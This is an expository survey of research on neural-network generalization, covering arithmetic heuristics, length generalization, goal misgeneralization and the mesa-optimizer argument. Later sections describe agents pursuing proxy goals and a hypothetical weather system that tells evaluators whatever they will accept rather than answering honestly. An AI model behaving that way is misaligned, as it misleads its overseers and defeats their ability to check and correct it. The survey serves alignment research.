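Heuristics differ from a rule partly in degree. The rotation circuit for modular addition also adds up scores from several components, but the right answer gets the highest total for every pair of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, support for the right answer is uneven, so a wrong answer sometimes gets the highest total. The researchers also defined the categories themselves, and a 60% threshold leaves room for structure that the categories miss.

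Pythia-6.9B, a model with public training checkpoints, did not replace one mechanism with another during training, at least after it became good at arithmetic. Its final heuristics appeared gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint tested. The model may never have switched to an exact method because such a method saves too few additional bits once heuristics cover most common sums.

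### Later studies of arithmetic

The heuristics carry over between different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights handle arithmetic written as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, and the shared ones usually implemented the same kinds of heuristic. A collection of heuristics can therefore generalize across question formats without being exact.

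When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated and not from separate circuits. But activity copied from a successful attempt already contains information about the answer. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can determine the answer in every format, but it shows less about why the original attempt failed. The model may have misread the problem, for example.

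*The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests instead that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it, with some noise, rather than switching cleanly between 0 and 1. Naganna and colleagues also mention two other accounts. In one, one pathway handles the approximate size of the answer and another handles its fine detail. In the other, models represent numbers as geometric shapes that support arithmetic. These accounts could all be partly right, because a neuron that responds to a range or a remainder could be one component of a larger geometric structure.

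### The orbit experiment

Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns, so training puts little pressure on it to do arithmetic exactly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights only on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The data contained 20 billion tokens and covered 10 million solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

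The model could not have memorized its training orbits. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 39 bits per solar system, which is too little for even two positions at 25.5 bits each. It must have learned something more general, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether this was Newtonian mechanics.

Their test, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a model generalizes from a small amount of new data:

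1. The researchers choose a theory of the domain that assigns a state to every input. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. They train a copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. They check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions and inputs with different states get different ones.

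In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, a model that bases its predictions on the board should give two such sequences the same label, even if it was trained on only one of them.

On this test, the orbit model did not generalize according to the Newtonian state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One depended only on a mass, through the cosine of a cosine, with no distance term. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the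 true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. The formulas alone are weak evidence for this, because a search program returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly error. The comparison with the other model is also uneven, because that model received the masses directly, while the orbit model had little chance of inferring them from positions. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun.

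Kepler's laws would predict the positions in the training data as accurately as Newton's, because the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse. Newtonian mechanics becomes necessary only for other tasks, such as computing forces. A model can therefore have a rule for its training domain and still lack the rule for a wider one.

The results on Othello avoid these problems because the moves completely determine the board. A transformer trained to predict moves was no better at giving identical boards the same label than one without that training (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. This is what we would expect if compression favors the simplest adequate solution,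 because the task rewards a model for knowing the legal moves and not for reconstructing the whole board.

### Recovering Newton's law

Changes to the training and architecture can make a transformer represent gravitational force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. The original model treated each of 7,000 possible values of a coordinate as a separate symbol and had to learn from data which values lay close together. Training gave it only a rough map of space, and a model needs distances to compute gravity. In a simpler test, a model with twice as many symbols needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

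Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks less sensitive to such errors, and they then predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used symbols.

These networks still did not favor Newton's law until the researchers limited how far back they could look. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

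r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are therefore enough for a prediction based on force. With a longer history, a network can also fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The researchers tested how accurately a linear formula could read each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
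|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so minimizing the error alone would not have led to the Newtonian solution. Networks learned that solution because the researchers had made the alternative hard to use. This supports the view that the architecture partly determines which solution is simplest, but the researchers already knew which restriction suited the law they wanted.

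The study by Liu and colleagues does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. It used simpler data, in which every sun had the same mass, and did not apply the inductive-bias probe. A linear readout shows that a network contains information about force, but not that the network would use it on a new task. They expect the Newtonian networks to perform better on unfamiliar systems, but did not test this.

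### Grokking in language models

If a language model starts with heuristics, further training might replace them with something more general. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for such a change in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorized once the loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions.

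Different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on the matching questions rose later, so the model did not begin to generalize all at once. In mathematics, the groups that took longer to reach a low loss also had a longer delay before accuracy rose.

The method may create part of this pattern. The researchers grouped the questions by when the model began consistently answering them correctly, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that time. Low loss also means something different in one-pass training, because the model can predict a passage accurately before it has seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might call this generalization rather than memorization.

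Changes inside the model are more informative. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of passages leveled off, different passages began to take more similar routes through the experts. This suggests that the model was replacing computations specific to one passage with shared ones, as in grokking. But a shared computation can be either a rule or a widely useful heuristic.

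Li and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues on multi-step reasoning in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. These models learned to reason without writing down intermediate steps, but only long after they had overfitted their training data. This finding extends grokking beyond arithmetic, but does not show that it occurs in ordinary pretraining.

### What written reasoning adds

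The strongest language models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and complete long programming tasks. They could do this even if they used heuristics in each single step, because they can write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Every token a transformer writes becomes input for the next one, so writing has the same effect as looping. Musat notes that this lets a transformer, in principle, carry out any computation.

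Writing out the steps also makes each one easier. In column addition, every step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A table of their results takes fewer than 900 bits, while a table of all sums up to 1,000 takes about 5 million. Heuristics that sometimes fail on three-digit numbers could still get all 200 cases right, and a model that applied them in the right order would be following a rule for addition.

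A long chain of steps needs either very reliable steps or a way to find mistakes. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps has no errors only 37% of the time. Mathematics and software have unusually good checks, because a proof checker or a set of tests can reject many wrong attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the check is perfect, 5,000 independent attempts will include a success more than 99% of the time. A model can also write a program that does arithmetic exactly. The model still needs to choose the right program, but its weights do not have to contain the rules of arithmetic.

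*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) measured how written reasoning affects accuracy on addition with two to six digits in three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The first version was trained on example answers, the second was trained further on preferences between answers, and the last was then trained with rewards for correct answers. On problems that the last version finished both with and without written reasoning, it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with it. The earlier versions had no statistically significant gain, but the difference in gain between the first version and the last was not significant either.

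Dalton also gave each version the reasoning that the others had written. All three were more accurate with the final version's text than with the earlier versions', so part of the improvement was in the text. The experiment does not show whether the models calculated from this text or copied an answer from it.

Dalton tested whether the written carries matter by blocking the model's attention to parts of its reasoning. Blocking only the step that used a carry had little more effect than blocking a random step, perhaps because the previous step usually stated the carry too. Blocking both steps changed the final version's answers significantly more often than blocking a random pair of steps. This is good evidence that the model uses that part of its reasoning, but weaker evidence that it uses the carry specifically, because blocking both steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the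 model from finishing.

The model's internal activity also contained information about carries, but Dalton could not use it to control the answers reliably. Swapping the activity between problems with different carries never produced the full expected answer in 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activity to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases with the final version of the model. These failures do not rule out an internal algorithm for addition, since the carry may be spread across parts of the network that the interventions missed. The written steps were not fully reliable either, and the final version often failed to finish its reasoning on six-digit problems.

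## How the simplest fit to the training data behaves outside it

A language model that adds with heuristics gets most sums right, but its training text does not determine its answers to the sums those heuristics miss. When the training examples leave out part of a domain, the network's bias toward some functions over others determines its answers there.

Two inputs are enough to show this. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is +1 or −1, and the true function is their product, x₁x₂. In training, x₂ is always +1, so the correct output always equals x₁. Four functions with outputs of +1 or −1 fit this training data perfectly.

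| Function | Answer for (+1, −1) | Answer for (−1, −1) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ (true) | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| (1 + x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂) / 2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) / 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The lowest-degree function is x₁, which is wrong whenever x₂ is −1. More examples of the same kind would not help, because all four functions give the same answers on them.

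### Lowest-degree fits

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studied which of these functions networks learn. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. To compare two fits, the researchers add up the squared coefficients of the highest-degree terms and prefer the fit with the smaller total. If the totals are equal, they compare the terms one degree lower, and so on, which singles out exactly one of the possible fits.

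The lowest-degree fit can be less obvious than x₁. Suppose the true function is the majority vote of three people, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority function has degree 3, but a function of degree 2 also fits:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

If the first two people vote −1 and the third votes +1, this function gives +1, although the majority voted −1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a random features model learns the lowest-degree fit to its training data. Such a model is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, which start at zero. The result holds when the true function depends on a fixed number of inputs, while the total number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons grow without limit. The activation function must also give the hidden neurons enough of each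 degree involved. ReLU meets this condition only partly, so its bias toward low degrees is weaker.

The result follows from the weight norm, because gradient descent started from zero finds the fit with the smallest norm. With d inputs, a product of k of them needs a squared norm of at least order dᵏ. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁x₂. Keeping the norm small led to the rule on modular addition, but here it leads to the wrong function.

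The researchers also proved that two kinds of linear network learn to almost ignore an input that stays constant in training. The proof assumes that the true function is a weighted sum of the inputs and that the network's starting weights are very small. For fully connected networks, it covers only two layers and needs a further condition on the starting weights.

For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers in which every position can attend to every other on three functions of 15 inputs, and the results were very close to the lowest-degree fits. Ordinary feedforward networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of low-degree and high-degree terms. On the two-input problem, such a mixture has the form

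(1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂

When x₂ is −1, this equals (1 − 2α)x₁, while the right answer is −x₁, so the sign is right only if α is above 0.5.

Language models use causal attention, in which each position uses information only from earlier ones. With causal attention and 16 inputs, α was close to zero for most positions of the two relevant inputs. Without position information, it reached 0.55 in one arrangement, where the two relevant inputs came first and the first of them was constant. Even then, the output for the unseen value had the right sign but only a tenth of the right size.

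Irrelevant inputs can also affect which rule a network learns. When the true function was the product of four inputs and one of them was constant during training, a transformer almost recovered the full product if it had no other inputs. It soon switched to the product of the three varying inputs as irrelevant inputs were added.

The same preference can prevent a network from handling longer inputs. *Parity* here means the product of all the inputs. Each −1 flips the sign of the product and each +1 leaves it unchanged, so an input with few −1s acts like a short one. Suppose there are two inputs, and the training data contains every combination with at most one −1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits this data is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It is correct on all three training combinations but gives −3 for (−1, −1), where the answer is +1.

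Abbe and colleagues studied the parity of k inputs, which is their product when each input is 1 or −1. They proved that if at most r inputs are −1 in training, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data has a squared error above C(k − 1, r)², where C(k − 1, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. With 15 inputs and a limit of 10, the bound is about a million, while a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The feedforward networks they trained learned less of the full product at lower limits. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) likewise proves that a lowest-degree learner ignores any input that stays constant in training, so it fails on every function that depends on such an input.

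### Short programs in a transformer's terms

Polynomial degree is not always the right measure of simplicity for a transformer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to decide whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the lowest-degree fit ignores them. In the test, a 0 could appear only among those five. The transformer was right every time, while the lowest-degree fit would have been right half the time.

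The researchers' explanation is that a transformer can search the whole input for a 0 with a single attention layer. Searching only the first 15 positions would take an extra restriction that does not improve the fit. They note that the result does not hold for ordinary feedforward networks.

Abbe and colleagues regard this case as an exception because every input matters to the answer. Their tests with irrelevant inputs support this, but those tests used products instead of this task. Even so, they suggest that minimum description length may often suit reasoning better than low degree.

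To measure what is simple for a transformer, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as a feedforward layer does. Another gathers information from earlier items that meet a condition, as attention does. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

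"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those in training if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be a short program in RASP-L, a programming language designed around what transformers can compute, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits it but fails on other inputs. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle with RASP-L as the language, except that only the length of the program counts.

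One such program counts from one number to another. It finds the latest start marker, reads the two endpoints, and checks the last number written. If that number is the second endpoint, the program stops. Otherwise, it writes the next number. None of these steps depends on how far the program has to count.

Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks with short programs and three for which they could not write one.

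| Task | Short program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 or more | Strong at 50 |
| Copying with repeated symbols | No | Up to 50 | Fails on longer inputs |
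| Addition | No | Varied | Chance level from 5 extra symbols |
| Parity | No | Varied | Chance level from 5 extra symbols |

A small change in a task can change the shortest program that solves it. In copying, for example, if every symbol in the string is different, an induction head can find where the symbol it just wrote appears in the original and copy the next one. If there are only two symbols, each occurs in many places, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

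Variety in sequence length also mattered. Networks that learned to count from sequences of a single length did not generalize to other lengths at all, perhaps because a program that always stops after the same number of steps would fit such data.

The conjecture predicts the outcomes well, but it is informal. The researchers wrote the programs by hand and had no general method for finding the shortest one. They do not claim that a trained transformer's weights implement these programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations and may not find the useful one.

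### A formal version

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner is given the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. Among transformers that can read inputs up to length n, it picks one that reproduces these answers and has nearly the smallest complexity. Complexity here combines the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, several weight norms, and a penalty on attention that depends on the distance between positions.

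If one fixed algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, the learner is correct on inputs up to length n once n is large enough. A suitable algorithm can use position only in restricted ways, such as looking at nearby items or following a repeating pattern. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so longer training data eventually rules out every wrong one.

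A language called C-RASP describes many of these algorithms. Its programs count the items that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether a string has more a's than b's.

The researchers also proved that no suitable algorithm can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. The information such an algorithm passes from the first half of an input to the second fits in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length therefore adds only a fixed number of bits, but copying a string twice as long requires twice as many.

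Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages with programs and failed on languages without one. The theorem does not fully explain this success, because it assumes perfect knowledge of all shorter inputs and a learner that reaches nearly the lowest complexity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes similar guarantees for an extended version of C-RASP, and these also depend on an idealized learner.

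### How long the training inputs must be

A guarantee that holds once training inputs are long enough is of little use if the required length is enormous. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) calculates this length for a learner that tries possible solutions from simplest to most complex and stops at the first that fits the training data. No other learner can guarantee success from shorter inputs.

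Suppose a learner chooses the finite automaton with the fewest states that fits its training data. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. If the true rule needs c states, seeing all inputs up to length 2c − 2 is enough to learn it, because any two automata with at most c states that compute different rules disagree on at least one of those inputs. Parity needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", so this learner gets it right at every length after seeing the seven strings of at most two bits. A learner that prefers low-degree polynomials fails on parity.

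The required length of training inputs for one-layer C-RASP programs grows at most with the square of the precision of the program's numbers. Chen and colleagues found a bound for two-layer programs only under restrictions. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a general bound for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. A bound exists for transformers with fixed precision, but it grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

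*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses program size to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory that transformers eventually generalize on tasks that have a C-RASP program. General parity has no such program, but parity with a limit on the number of a's does, and transformers often fail to generalize on it in experiments.

They answer that the program exists but is long. To accept strings with an even number of a's and at most 128 of them, it has to list the 65 even counts from 0 to 128. Testing whether there are more than 64 a's takes only one comparison with a seven-bit number. They proved that the number of examples sufficient for generalization is at most exponential in program size. When k sets the limit, this bound grows exponentially with k for parity but only as a power of k for the comparison.

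They trained identical four-layer transformers on both tasks, with strings of up to 256 symbols, and tested them on strings of 513 to 768. Accuracy was 98.4% on the comparison task and 74.2% on limited parity. The parity score is no better than that of a network that checked only whether there were too many a's. Such a network would have scored at least 75%, because half the test strings were correct and another quarter had an even number of a's but exceeded the limit.

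The experiment supports the idea that program size matters, although the theorem gives only an upper bound on the data needed. Some of the difficulty arose even without extrapolation, since with a limit of 64 a's the network reached only 93.4% on new strings of the lengths it had trained on.

The number and length of the training examples both affect how the simplest fit behaves outside them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studied a learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the examples. Like the random networks of Mingard and colleagues, this learner favors simple functions.

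Their bound depends on C, a length by which any disagreement between the learned function and the rule must be able to appear. The bound on the error for long inputs is proportional to

1 / (N · a(K))

where N is the number of examples and K their maximum length. With s different symbols, a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however many examples there are.

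Suppose there are two symbols and C is 15. For K = 15, a(K) is 1 in 32,768, and for K = 30 it is about 0.57. Doubling the maximum length from 15 to 30 therefore lowers the bound as much as using almost 19,000 times as many examples. Increasing the length further helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. The formula for C gives very large values for realistic networks, so the bound is more useful for comparing training sets than for choosing an exact length. In the paper's experiments, longer examples also often helped more than a larger number of short ones.

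### Changing which programs are short

Recurrent networks do well on all 17 formal languages that Huang and colleagues tested, including the four without C-RASP programs. In one of those four, a string of a's, b's and e's is correct if the last letter other than e is a b. A recurrent network can store the latest a or b and replace it whenever a new one arrives. A transformer has to find it among all the earlier letters, and no C-RASP program can do that for strings of every length.

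Position encodings, which give a transformer each item's position, also change which programs are available. A program can test whether a string of only a's has an even length using just positions marked alternately odd and even. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot do this without position information. The marks do not solve parity when b's are mixed in, because an item's position no longer shows how many a's came before it.

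The format of the data can have a similar effect. Carries move from right to left, but a transformer writing a sum in the usual order starts with the leftmost digit, so it may have to examine every column first. Zhou and colleagues reversed the digits so that each step needs only two digits and the previous result. They also put matching labels before corresponding digits so that the network didn't have to calculate positions. When the training sums had more than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries.

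Written-out steps help for the same reason. For parity, the network wrote down whether the count so far was odd or even each time it reached a 1, again with labels to mark positions. All runs trained on inputs up to length 40 were perfect at length 50. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, extra steps that seemed natural to people needed a longer program than the original task, and they made both the steps and the final answers less accurate.

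Looping can replace some of this writing. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives short programs of this kind for copying, parity and addition that repeat more times for longer inputs. Transformers trained to loop a suitable number of times generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives in the study.

### Where a capability is likely to break

Addition in the usual digit order shows how to look for likely failures. Zhou and colleagues' transformers, given labels that matched up corresponding digits, handled longer sums when the numbers were random, but not when carries ran through many columns. In a random sum, an incoming carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so it passes through five given columns in a row one time in 100,000.

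A program that looks only a few columns to the right would therefore be correct on almost every random sum, and shorter than one that follows a carry across the whole number. To remove this advantage, the researchers made long carries as common in training as short ones. The transformers then learned to add longer numbers in the usual order too, including sums with the longest carries.

A capability is thus likely to fail on inputs where the shortest program in the network's own terms differs from the rule, if training included no such inputs. To find these inputs, developers can look for features that are constant or almost constant in the training data, such as an input that never changes, a narrow range of lengths or the absence of long carries. They can then ask whether relying on that feature would give the network a shorter program for the training answers, and test the network on inputs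 where the feature changes. The search is easier when researchers already know the rule, as they do for addition. Zhou and colleagues could not say in advance how much variety a task needs, because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable.

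## Which goal a simplicity preference selects

Developers can correct a network's addition by training it on sums with long carries, because each sum has one right answer. A wrong goal is harder to correct. An agent with a wrong model of its surroundings runs into obstacles and loses reward, but it loses nothing by having a wrong goal as long as the intended goal calls for the same actions. More data of the same kind cannot separate the two goals, so the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily.

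### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

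The training levels varied in many other ways, which gave the agent robust skills but did not determine which goal it learned. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. In a repeat of the experiment by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level.

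Langosco and colleagues use "proxy" for a goal that correlates with the intended one during training. They expect a proxy to be easier to learn when it uses simpler features or gives feedback more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which took one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When it was then given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use, and occasionally tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

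The simpler goal is not always obvious. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither "yellow" nor "line" has a clearly shorter description, so the preference for color must come from how this kind of network learns.

The CoinRun agent did not have one consistent goal. One part of it chose actions, while another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, leaving the place with the highest estimates. People who argue about how many bits a goal takes usually assume that a network stores one goal, which was not true of this agent.

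### Making rare cases count

Developers may find it hard to supply that two percent of levels if they do not know which situations separate the goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare such situations can be. They call a level "distinguishing" if the best behavior under the proxy can be poor under the intended goal.

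Suppose the total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that follows the proxy. For example, if 1% of the levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.01 of the best average reward, the agent may fail on every distinguishing level. It could lose most of its reward in a setting where such levels are common.

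The researchers' alternative uses regret, the difference between what an agent earns on a level and the most any agent could earn there. A second program, the adversary, selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs to a corner while the reward is elsewhere, it gets more such levels until it changes its behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible loses at most ε under any mix of levels. The proof does not depend on which goal is simpler.

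They tested this with a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. Ordinary training samples levels at random, and the table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before it produced the intended goal.

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
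| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also made small edits to difficult levels and used the exact maximum reward for each level. It worked well on all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Outside such simple mazes, developers rarely know the maximum reward. When the same method had to estimate that maximum from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The distinguishing levels in that task have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance, and the method underestimated the regret. The methods also could not help if distinguishing levels never appeared, unless the edits could create them.

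Regret-based training also depends on giving the right reward on the distinguishing levels, which developers can't do if they don't know the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. If nobody measured the sunshine, the developers can't check its answers about sunshine. An honest system would give its best estimate, while another might predict which answer the evaluators would accept. Both would earn full reward wherever the evaluators are right.

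Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The theorem does not establish whether an honest or a dishonest system is more likely, which depends on what else training favors, such as simplicity.

### Whether compression favors learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider networks that represent a goal internally, rather than only behaving as if they had one. They define a mesa-optimizer as a learned model that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. They argue that pressure toward short descriptions favors such models.

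Their example is a maze. If it has 1,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, a list of the right turns takes 1,000 bits, and each further maze of this size adds another 1,000. A program that searches for a path has the same length for any maze. If that length is 3,000 bits, the program is shorter than the list for four such mazes, or for a single maze with more than 3,000 junctions.

A second argument concerns where the work of finding good actions takes place. Training can spend its effort on preparing responses to N different situations, or on building a model that searches when a situation arises. The effort available for each situation is

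(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is the total effort spent in training, x is how much searching the model does in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build a model that can search that much. If each unit of search costs 100 units of training effort, the expression becomes P/N + x(1 − 100/N). More search then helps only if there are more than 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

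Both arguments leave out running time, which can be very long even for a short search program. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favor learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimizer. The conjecture matters for networks that process their input in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, because circuit size describes their limits better than program length does. Looping or written reasoning relaxes those limits and should make search more likely.

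Gradient descent also has to reach the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search algorithm may not improve performance at all until a large part of it is in place. A similar obstacle probably kept Lan and colleagues' genetic search from finding a compact memory for nested brackets.

If training produces an optimizer, its objective may still be a proxy for the intended one. Many more objectives agree with the intended one on the training data than agree with it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect several of the proxies to be simpler to describe than the intended objective. In their analogy with evolution, humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA to aim directly at spreading their genes. Food and pain are closely tied to sensory input, so aims based on them have short descriptions.

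The analogy applies less well to language models. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the intended objective needs an especially long description when the inputs contain little information about it. A language model's training text contains a lot of information about what people want, whereas early humans had no information about DNA.

A penalty on running time would not solve the problem of proxies, because a model with the intended objective has to compute how each action serves it, and a model with a proxy objective can skip this step. Hubinger and colleagues also expect proxies to develop first, since an agent that pursues the intended objective through proxies needs all the same parts plus a model of how they are connected.

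### Simple goals and complex values

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training can favor a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one. They don't assume that the model searches internally. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a heuristic that complies with them in most training cases could be much simpler than one that complies in every training case.

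In this argument the aligned solution fits the data better, unlike in CoinRun, where the two goals fit equally well. The Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity can still favor the simpler solution until there is enough data. More data should help eventually, but developers would not know how much they need. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning a model or storing its weights with fewer digits, as companies do to run models on phones, also trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

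The measure of simplicity here is the local learning coefficient, and the argument requires it to be higher for the aligned solution. Nobody has measured this for human values. A model that already represents moral distinctions after pretraining might need only a small change to act on them.

The experimental support comes from Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers on regression tasks. Training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more accurate one, which is evidence for the mechanism. But the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, so the result gives no reason to expect simpler solutions to be worse.

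### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that simplicity pulls capabilities in one direction but leaves goals undetermined. He does not claim that bad goals are simpler. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about counting apples follow from the laws of arithmetic. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well" with one free parameter, which is what the system optimizes for. Nothing of similar strength pulls that parameter toward the intended goal.

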